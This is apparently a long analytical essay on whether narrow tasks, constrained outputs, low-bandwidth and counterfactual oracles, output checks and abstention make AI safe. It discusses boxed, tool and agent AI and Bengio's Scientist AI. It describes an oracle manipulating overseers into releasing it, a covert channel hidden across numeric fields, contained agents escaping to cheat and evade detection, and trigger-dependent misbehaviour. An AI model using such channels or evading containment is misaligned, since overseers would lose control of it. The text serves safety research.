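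A summary made only of text copied from the source can still mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports that human checkers found at least one problem in 30.3% of 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 extractive systems. One article said that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, then that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. The next sentence began "That's why" and described an Indian army team that planned to collect the waste. One summary copied these sentences without the one about trash, so it implied that the team was going because most climbers fail. Another system, which copied parts of sentences, joined "More than 200 climbers have died" with "to clean up the trash".

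Most of the problems were less serious than these. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing clear to refer to, and in 10.7% a sentence had lost context it needed, such as the statement before a "but". Only 3.9% contained a word that now referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% made a false connection between sentences. A further 4.9% misled readers only through what they selected, as the two accounts of the surveyor's report did. Four of the five automatic checks that Zhang and colleagues tried had little or no correlation with people's judgements.

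The program with the fewest problems always copied the first three sentences of the article. This method involves no choice, so it can't favour one outcome over another, but it leaves out anything important that appears later.

### Closed lists and grammars

Developers can also give a model a closed list of permitted answers, such as "urgent" and "routine". A program enforces the list by blocking forbidden tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens:

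p′(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and 0 otherwise

A grammar, which is a set of rules defining which strings are well formed, extends the same method to longer outputs. It can require JSON, for instance, a format of named fields that other software can read. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe how a program blocks each token that would break the rules. The output will then always have the right fields if the model finishes writing it. But if a field accepts free text, the model can write anything in it, including an answer to a question it should have translated.

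An answer in a valid form can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is the description of the permitted fields and values. Software usually reports an error when it receives a malformed answer, but it will accept a permitted label even if the label is wrong.

The blocking can create a wrong label. Suppose a model must summarize an X-ray report as "fracture" or "no fracture", but somebody has attached the wrong file. Without a restriction, the model would give "no report found" a probability of 0.70, "fracture" 0.25 and "no fracture" 0.05. The program allows "no" as a first word because "no fracture" begins with it, and "no" has a total probability of 0.75. After "no", the program allows only "fracture". The output is therefore "no fracture" 75% of the time, although the model gave "fracture" five times the probability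 of "no fracture".

Lee and colleagues call this kind of blocking myopic because it considers one token at a time. Comparing complete permitted answers instead would give "no fracture" about 17% here. This comparison is easy with two labels but impractical for most grammars. Neither method solves the main problem in the example, that the list has no entry for a missing report.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking never makes the correct answer less likely, if the list includes that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. The example fits their theorem, since the probability of "fracture" stays at 0.25 and "no fracture" gains all the probability that the blocked answer lost. In their experiments, restrictions often helped. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, allowing only four-letter answers raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model,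 from 60.7% to 66.1% with one way of extracting the answer. The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers this way was 17.4%.

A list of allowed answers must include the correct one. If a pharmacy's list lacks a newly approved drug, a model that must choose from the list will record the wrong drug whenever a doctor prescribes the new one.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the closed list into a general design for a machine that its owners don't trust. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it will do whatever earns the most reward, and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write any text will write that message.

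Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the owners could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. The design also confines the oracle's reward to a single answer, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

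They illustrate the danger with a question that has 1,024 possible answers. Suppose the owners are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Five bits can distinguish 32 messages, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. The two halves can combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of those are safe. The safety of a set of answers L does not imply the safety of L × L, the set of all pairs of answers from L.

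Splitting an answer between two oracles works if the owners can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before running the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can expect a larger reward from supplying its half of a message that gets them both released.

An invoice reader that outputs each total in an eight-digit field can convey about 26.6 bits per invoice, or about 26,600 bits across 1,000 invoices, far more than a paragraph of text contains. If developers train the model on one invoice at a time and score each total separately, nothing in its training rewards spreading a message across many invoices, but the limit on each field would not prevent it.

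A safe list also doesn't prevent the oracle from influencing what it predicts. If people ask which company's shares will rise most, its answer may persuade investors to buy those shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. Transcription and document reading meet this condition, because writing a transcript doesn't change what the speaker said. But they are poorly suited to a short list of answers, since a transcriber must be able to write any sentence that somebody might say.

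### Checking a transcript before anyone uses it

For tasks that need a free choice of words, developers can test the output before passing it on, most directly by comparing it with the input. Kuang and colleagues had speech recognizers choose among their most likely tokens by how well each fit the audio. They report that this reduced unwanted translation, compliance with spoken instructions, repetition and missing speech in four systems, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary recordings.

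In *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (Saon, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a CTC recognizer writes a draft and a language model checks it. If the recognizer is confident about every slice of audio, the program accepts the draft immediately. Otherwise, the language model computes the probability of each token in the draft, and the program accepts the draft if every probability exceeds a threshold, which was 20% in the most accurate setting. If a token fails, the language model keeps the text before it and writes the rest freely.

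This combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model writing the whole transcript. Its word error rate averaged 5.58% on eight English test sets, compared with 5.75% for the language model. In one speech from the European Parliament, the draft correctly ended with "do more", whereas the language model continued with "businesses are". But the combination sets no firm limit, because the work goes back to an open-ended decoder whenever a draft fails the check.

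A second model can also judge or correct a transcript without hearing the audio. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models with a simple prompt to correct a recognizer's text and output nothing else. Given the transcript "where is the nist hotel", a model replied that it could not answer the question. It made the same mistake as Google's translator by treating the text as a question to itself. In other cases, a model added a new line of dialogue to a story or returned nothing. On a set of Mandarin recordings, correcting the transcripts with DeepSeek-V2 and the simple prompt raised the character error rate from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model inserted characters.

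Fang and colleagues then divided the work into three stages:

1. The model decides whether the transcript contains an error. If it finds none, the program keeps the original.
2. The model finds the doubtful word, considers its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and chooses one. It repeats this until it is confident in the correction or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
3. The model checks that the answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If either check fails, the program keeps the original.

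In one example, the method changed "bread a new generation of bakers" to "breed a new generation of bakers". Most of the improvement over the plain request came from the first stage, which cut the error rate to 8.19% by leaving many sentences unchanged. All three stages together lowered it to 4.69%, slightly below the rate for the uncorrected transcripts.

Keeping the original whenever a check fails is useful because the reader then gets a transcript no worse than the recognizer's own. But it helps only when a check fails, and here the model checked its own corrections. The model suggested changes to 2,043 sentences, of which the program rejected 475 and accepted 1,568. The accepted changes made 383 faulty sentences fully correct and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. A program could add a firm limit by rejecting any correction that changes more than, say, two words. This would have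 blocked the reply about the hotel even if the model had approved it, but it would also block the repair of a badly garbled sentence.

### Declining to answer

When the evidence is too weak to support any answer, it may be best for a model to give none, which researchers call abstention. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) studied abstention in models that answer questions about text in images and videos, where misreading "50 mph" as "60 mph" could cause an accident. The simplest method, telling the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, hardly worked, and on some tests the models almost never used the phrase.

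The researchers had more success with probes, small networks that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer is right. They trained a probe on each layer of the model and combined the predictions of the best five by vote. The most useful layers were usually in the middle, which suggests that a model's internal state can contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output.

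They scored each method by how often it kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. Averaged over four question sets, the probes scored 75.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 72.2% for a copy of the model trained as a judge and 42.7% for the request to say "I don't know". For Gemma3-12B, the same kind of probe scored 72.7%, slightly above the 71.4% for generating several answers and measuring how well they agreed.

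Abstention also withholds some correct answers. On the broadest collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have answered about 44% of the questions correctly if it had answered them all. With the probes, the scores imply that it answered about 41% of the questions and got 78% of those right. It withheld the rest, and roughly a fifth of the withheld answers were correct. A user would see far fewer wrong answers, but about one in five of the answers shown would still be wrong.

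Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. Yao and colleagues trained probes on questions about charts, maps and web pages, then tested them on the other collections. The probes made the right decision for Qwen only 53.7% of the time. Comparing several answers, which needs no trained probe, scored 68.0%.

Speech recognizers contain similar signals. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell speech from other sounds using Whisper's internal state, even when Whisper produced confident text for both. On recordings of read speech, another classifier predicted hallucinations with 83.6% accuracy.

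A detector that is right 83.6% of the time on both good and bad transcripts would mostly flag good ones, because hallucinations are rare in ordinary speech. Koenecke and colleagues found them in 1.4% of interview clips. At that rate, the detector would catch about 12 of the 14 hallucinations in 1,000 clips, but it would also flag about 162 good transcripts. Discarding everything it flagged would delete far more real speech than invented speech, so it would be better to have a person check those clips.

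### What the limits cost

A tight limit prevents a model from using some of its ability. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares speech recognizers of many designs, and in its March 2026 results the best CTC recognizer for English ranked 34th. The table compares looser and tighter restrictions, using word error rates for speech and accuracy for reasoning tasks.

| Source | Looser | Tighter | Score, looser | Score, tighter |
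|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastav and colleagues | Best open-ended decoder, English | Best CTC recognizer, English | 5.42% errors | 7.40% errors |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Meta's 7B recognizer with an open-ended decoder, five languages | Meta's 7B recognizer with CTC, five languages | 4.39% errors | 5.84% errors |
| Saon and colleagues | Language model writes everything | Program accepts nearly every CTC draft | 5.75% errors | 6.56% errors |
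| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-32B answers freely | Qwen3-32B follows an enforced format | 67.1% correct | 59.1% correct |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 answers freely | Claude Haiku 4.5 follows enforced JSON | 78.6% correct | 80.2% correct |

The best CTC speech recognizer made about as many errors as Whisper large-v3, at 7.44%, and ran almost 19 times as fast. An organization that now uses Whisper could therefore adopt the more restrictive CTC design for English without losing accuracy on these tests.

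How much accuracy a model loses when it must use a set format depends on how developers impose the format. Lee and colleagues tested six models whose parameters are public and found that all of them became less accurate on average. Asking for the format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the newer commercial models they tested lost little or nothing, but GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the software forced it to answer in XML, a structured format. Its accuracy did not fall this way with JSON.

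Much of the accuracy loss occurs because the model has to reason and format its answer at the same time. Accuracy largely recovered when Lee and colleagues let a model reason freely first and then put its answer into the required format. Letting the model reason first doesn't weaken the limit if only the final answer leaves the system. A model could write pages of reasoning before choosing "yes" or "no", and the answer would still carry only one bit.

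Other limits remove something the task needs. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that restricting a document reader to the Greek alphabet made its Greek much worse. A closed list of allowed translations would have to cover every sentence anyone might want translated. A program can cap a translation's length and restrict its alphabet, but these limits don't stop a model from answering a question instead of translating it. If the text asks for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" is shorter than the translated question and uses the same alphabet.

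## What the failures mean for boxed, oracle and tool AI

Boxing restricts where an AI model's output can go, but not what the output contains. A translation model on a sealed computer can therefore answer a question it was supposed to translate, without breaching the box. Other proposals for safe AI restrict other things, and most of them never relied on a narrow task.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Does it need a narrow task? |
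|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Routes to the world | The content of the output | No |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The list of possible answers | The choice from the list | No, but the answer must fit a list |
| Counterfactual oracle | What earns a reward | The content and length of answers | No, but a program must be able to score the answer |
| Karnofsky's tool | The role: the AI reports and people act | The content of the report | No |
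| Drexler's services | Each system's task, training score and resources | What the system knows | Yes |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | What training can reward | What people ask, and what they do with the answers | No |

The failures in transcription, document reading and translation therefore count most directly against Drexler's argument. They affect the other proposals wherever people hoped a narrow task would limit behavior that the proposal itself doesn't restrict.

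### What a box leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a perfect box, in which the AI can affect the world only through its answers. A capable oracle might still use those answers to trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the "oracle" won its release surprisingly often. The earlier paper *Thinking inside the box* covers manipulation by the oracle and the choice of safe questions as well as physical security, according to LessWrong. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

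Armstrong and O'Rourke already assumed that an unrestricted oracle could write a dangerous message, so Whisper's invented sentences add nothing new to their argument. The sentences matter more to someone who wants to use a box to control where the output goes and a narrow task to control what it contains. No prompt, fine-tuning or limit on form can guarantee that a translation model's task will control what its output contains.

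Boxes can also fail to isolate the AI inside them. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. This failure had nothing to do with a narrow task.

### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle limits what an untrusted machine can write. Their counterfactual oracle lets the machine write freely but removes the reward for manipulating its readers.

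After the oracle answers, a random event determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people will. In that case the software switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

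R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity people asked about, such as a share price in three months. S is a score for how well o matches F, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the oracle could write a message that would persuade any reader to release it. If someone reads the message, I_E is 0 and the oracle gets no reward. After an erasure, the automated system scores the message as a forecast, and it scores badly. An honest forecast also gets no reward when people read it, but it scores well after an erasure. The oracle has to choose its answer without knowing which case will arise, so an honest forecast gets more reward on average. People therefore get an honest forecast whenever they read the oracle's answer.

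The score must also make the best estimate the most profitable answer. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A simple one is −(F − o)², for which

expected score = −(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)²

The variance and the mean both refer to a world in which nobody saw the answer. The oracle can't change either one, so it does best by setting o equal to the mean.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 fictional companies whose profits ranged from 25 down to 0 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict profits using only episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would have made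 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do better to predict 10.5 for the same company. The profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5, which is 10.5. The forecast would be right because publishing it had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle is wrong about published cases because it isn't rewarded for taking this effect into account.

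The design only suits questions whose answers a program can score after an erasure. An answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased cases. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could then earn its reward by predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

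Transcription fits these conditions well. In the erased cases, a person could transcribe the recording without seeing the machine's version, and a program could compare the two. Ordinary speech recognition training already works much the same way. Radford and colleagues scored Whisper against existing transcripts, so Whisper could not improve its score by influencing a reader. It still writes "Thanks for watching" when given noise. The right reward removes a motive for manipulation, if a system can have one, but it doesn't make the system accurate on inputs where training fell short. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid that problem by assuming an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

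### A tool has to explain its results

In Karnofsky's proposal, a tool AI's safety comes from its role, so he did not assume that it would be narrow. But his instructions for a tool include summarizing the calculation in a form the user can follow, and the input only loosely constrains what a summary says.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed this step in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a more advanced machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans may be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. The machine therefore has to select what to tell the user, and its programmers have to define what makes a selection good.

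Yudkowsky thought the obvious definitions would go wrong. If the program scores explanations by how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads to a good outcome. If it scores them by how accurate the user's beliefs become, it may tell the user something true but harmful. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near, and the patient takes their own life, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

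He also doubted that the calculation itself would be as simple as Karnofsky's route planner suggests. General problems have too many possible actions for a program to check them all. Anyone can verify a Rubik's Cube solution in seconds, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A machine that outdid them would have to invent new methods, and its answer would depend on what its search happened to find as well as on its goal.

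Karnofsky's defenders can fairly answer part of this by saying that a tool could show its results in a fixed format, as a map does, without being scored on how its words affect the user. Yudkowsky's stories about explanations would then not apply. A language model that writes reports is less like a map, particularly if its developers trained it with rewards for outputs that people prefer, because those rewards depend on how the output affects a reader.

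The evidence from summaries supports a weaker version of Yudkowsky's objection, one that doesn't assume the tool has a flawed goal. In the clinical notes that doctors checked, omissions caused more major errors than inventions did. A report with no false sentences may still lead its user to choose badly if it leaves out something important, such as the cracked wall in the house example.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

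Even if people could build a tool AI safely, it would still have to compete with agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win, for two reasons.

The first is economic. If a person takes up half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, so a firm that removes the person gains a great deal. People also contribute less as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including misclicks. Gwern adds that people use a map's directions only because they want to arrive.

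The second reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to collect, where to look more closely and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. Gwern gives a short proof that agents do at least as well as tools, and better when actions help, because an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to do nothing.

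Even transcription would benefit from a little agency, although the recording already contains everything that the transcript should. A medical scribe that could ask the doctor to repeat a mumbled drug name would make fewer errors than one that had to guess. There is also commercial pressure to build agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the 2025 World Economic Forum that companies were investing heavily in them, and Fortune (2026) reports that he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

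Gwern's argument also weakens the premise about human readers. The more often a tool is right, the less its users check it, until they follow its suggestions without much thought. Many drivers use Google Maps this way. Gwern points out that their combined route choices change the traffic the program predicts, and can slow down a whole district.

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, replies that competition is a poor reason to give up on oracles. Any safe design will have a more powerful but less safe alternative, so society will eventually have to agree not to build the alternative. Byrnes thinks oracles are a good place to set that limit. Oracles need not stay weak, because they could help their owners design better ones. Turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would take more technical work than removing the safeguards from an existing agent. The rule would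 also be simple enough for outside auditors to check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen", where an AGI is an AI with general, human-level ability.

Byrnes assumes throughout that somebody has already made oracles honest, and according to a 2022 note, the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The rule about pixels has a more specific weakness, because an auditor could confirm that a system only draws on a screen without learning whether the text on the screen is what the task calls for. Google's translator stayed within the rule even while it was answering questions.

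Drexler's defence is different, and he has changed it. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. In 2023, he looked back at his report and noted that one general language model could translate, summarize, hold conversations and write code. He took this as support for his wider picture, because developers can cheaply fit a general model to a focused role with fine-tuning and prompts, and each job can still be short and separate from the next. He judged that models adapted this way would be imperfectly focused but still limited in scope. He also conceded that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous agent if prompted to.

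In the 2019 version, the translator was safe because it would be unable to plan a route. In the newer version, it may well be able to plan one, and safety depends on the role that people and software give it. The Google Translate case fits the newer version better. The system had abilities that translation doesn't require, but in the published tests it only wrote a short answer. The surrounding software kept it within limits by giving it one text at a time and displaying the result.

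### Scientist AI

Bengio accepts that there is market demand for agents, and proposes a system without aims, called Scientist AI, that could monitor them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea in February 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. He founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system.

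The full safety argument appeared in July 2026 as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. At the centre of the design is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Developers would build and use it in stages:

1. Software rewrites the training texts so that each claim carries its source. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said "Hello!", and a claim about a drug becomes a record that a certain author made that claim.
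2. The predictor learns to explain these records by estimating which underlying facts are true. One fact may explain why many people made the same claim.
3. Training uses a fixed set of data. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and never choose between versions on that basis.
4. When the system is in use, a separate program asks the predictor how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

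If the rewriting worked, it would prevent the mistake that Google's translator made. The predictor would receive "Please reply in English" as a fact about what a letter contains, not as an instruction to follow. But *Safety from Honesty* gives only requirements for the rewriting software, not a finished method, and leaves prompt injection for later work.

The approach also differs from boxing. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already had aims, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop any. Their main result is an upper limit on the chance of failure:

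probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by training error. C is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. We might expect R to be small because serious harm would usually take many false reassurances that fit together. If a plan needed 30 of them, and a randomly chosen predictor independently gave each one with a probability of one in ten, the chance of getting all 30 would be one in 10³⁰. We might expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Real networks are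 not random, and their errors are often related, so both arguments need experimental tests.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explicitly limits its argument to the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It excludes misuse by people, isolated honest mistakes, and larger agents that someone builds around the predictor. An invented sentence in a transcript is an honest mistake in this sense, so the failures of transcription systems neither support nor undermine the paper's central claim.

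In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised the project up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products should appear in 2027. They will first be used to estimate whether an action by another AI system could cause harm, and to block it if the risk is too high. Critics worry that the project will arrive too late to matter, since the leading companies are moving quickly and matching their systems is expensive.

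### Errors or strategies?

Whisper's invented sentences can support two opposite conclusions. One is that they are only errors. "Thanks for watching" advances no plan, and a system that writes it when the audio is the sound of a drill is a bad transcriber that needs better engineering. The other is that the task does not determine the output. If a speech recognizer can write a sentence nobody said, a system with aims could write one that served those aims.

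The second conclusion needs more careful wording, because a wrong output is consistent with the premise that the input determines the correct one. However, a single wrong output is enough to refute the inference from "only one output is correct" to "only one output is possible".

A counterexample is much weaker evidence about a model's intentions. If an accountant accidentally types 5,100 instead of 1,500, the slip proves that the ledger accepts wrong figures, so a thief could enter them too, but it isn't evidence that the accountant is a thief. None of the studies of transcription, document reading, translation or summarization caught a model using its freedom of wording to serve an aim it had developed by itself. Even in the paraphrase experiment, the researchers had planted the model's preference.

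*Safety from Honesty* proposes a way to recognize such an aim from behaviour. If a system reliably brings about an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach, it is probably aiming at that outcome. By this test, the known failures look like errors, because Whisper's closing lines bring about nothing and the false statement about psychedelic mushrooms was a single case.

The test doesn't cover systems that nobody has caught misbehaving, so it helps to ask where an aim could come from. *Safety from Honesty* names two sources: a model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, and a model that developers reward for pleasing people may learn to influence them. A translator built on a general chatbot model is exposed to both, while one trained only on pairs of sentences has little exposure to either.

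General models of that kind have behaved strategically in other settings. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. They had tools and long assignments, which a translator lacks, so their conduct is weak evidence about translation. But it does make "it only translates" a poor reason for confidence in a translator built on a similar model. A model's history is a better guide than its current task to whether it could have aims.

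The evidence is mixed on whether invented words disappear as models improve, as one might expect if they were merely errors. Some newer transcription and document-reading models invent less text. But the large version of Whisper added more words to Indian-accented English than the medium version did, and the models that read the Uruguayan archive most accurately made errors that were harder to see.

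Even a steady fall in errors would not settle the dispute, because both accounts predict it. A system without aims would make fewer mistakes as it improved, and so would a capable system with aims, because careless mistakes would lose it the trust of its users. Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy does count in favour of safety in their design, because training penalizes every departure from the honest answer. But that penalty is weak when departures are rare, since a translator that altered one document in a million would have almost the same average error as one that altered none.

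The harm an error does also depends on whether readers catch it. Suppose an AI scribe writes a million clinical notes, 1% of them contain a serious falsehood, and doctors catch 90% of these. They miss 1,000. A better scribe then cuts the falsehoods to 0.1%, or 1,000 notes, but doctors come to trust it and catch only half. They now miss 500, so a tenfold drop in falsehoods only halves the number that get through. If the doctors stopped checking altogether, all 1,000 would get through, as many as with the worse scribe.

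A false diagnosis can injure a patient whether or not anything intended it, so errors can be dangerous as well as a sign of unreliability. The claim that errors show only unreliability is more reasonable for the catastrophes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, which would take many errors that all lead toward the same outcome.

Errors that do push the same way could be rare enough to escape testing. Suppose a company checks 10,000 translations and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of altered translations were 0.03%, the company would still get this result about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). It therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 300 altered documents a day if it translated a million.

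That calculation holds only if the test resembles ordinary use. An alteration that depended on a trigger could be much harder to find, like the misaligned answers that the model gave only when a certain phrase appeared. If the trigger occurred in one document in ten million, a random test of 10,000 documents would have about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

Human translators and conventional software, such as the software in Xerox's copiers, can also fail in ways that no test covers, so this objection isn't a special reason to distrust AI. But it does mean a low error rate can't prove that a system is safe.

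Researchers can test whether a system's errors favour a particular company by swapping names, which is more efficient than waiting for errors to turn up. They could have the system translate 1,000 contracts, then swap the buyer's and seller's names and have it translate them again. If the wrong amounts consistently favour the same company in both versions, the errors depend on the name. Suppose 38 of 40 wrong amounts favour the same company. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, that company would be favoured 38 or more times in fewer than one in a billion such tests. The researchers would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a name that the model often confuses with a number.

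This kind of test becomes weaker as systems improve, because it relies on counting errors. If only three wrong amounts remain and all of them favour the same company, chance would produce that result one time in eight. For a very accurate translator, the researchers would need far more contracts or some other reason to trust it, such as knowledge of how its developers trained it.
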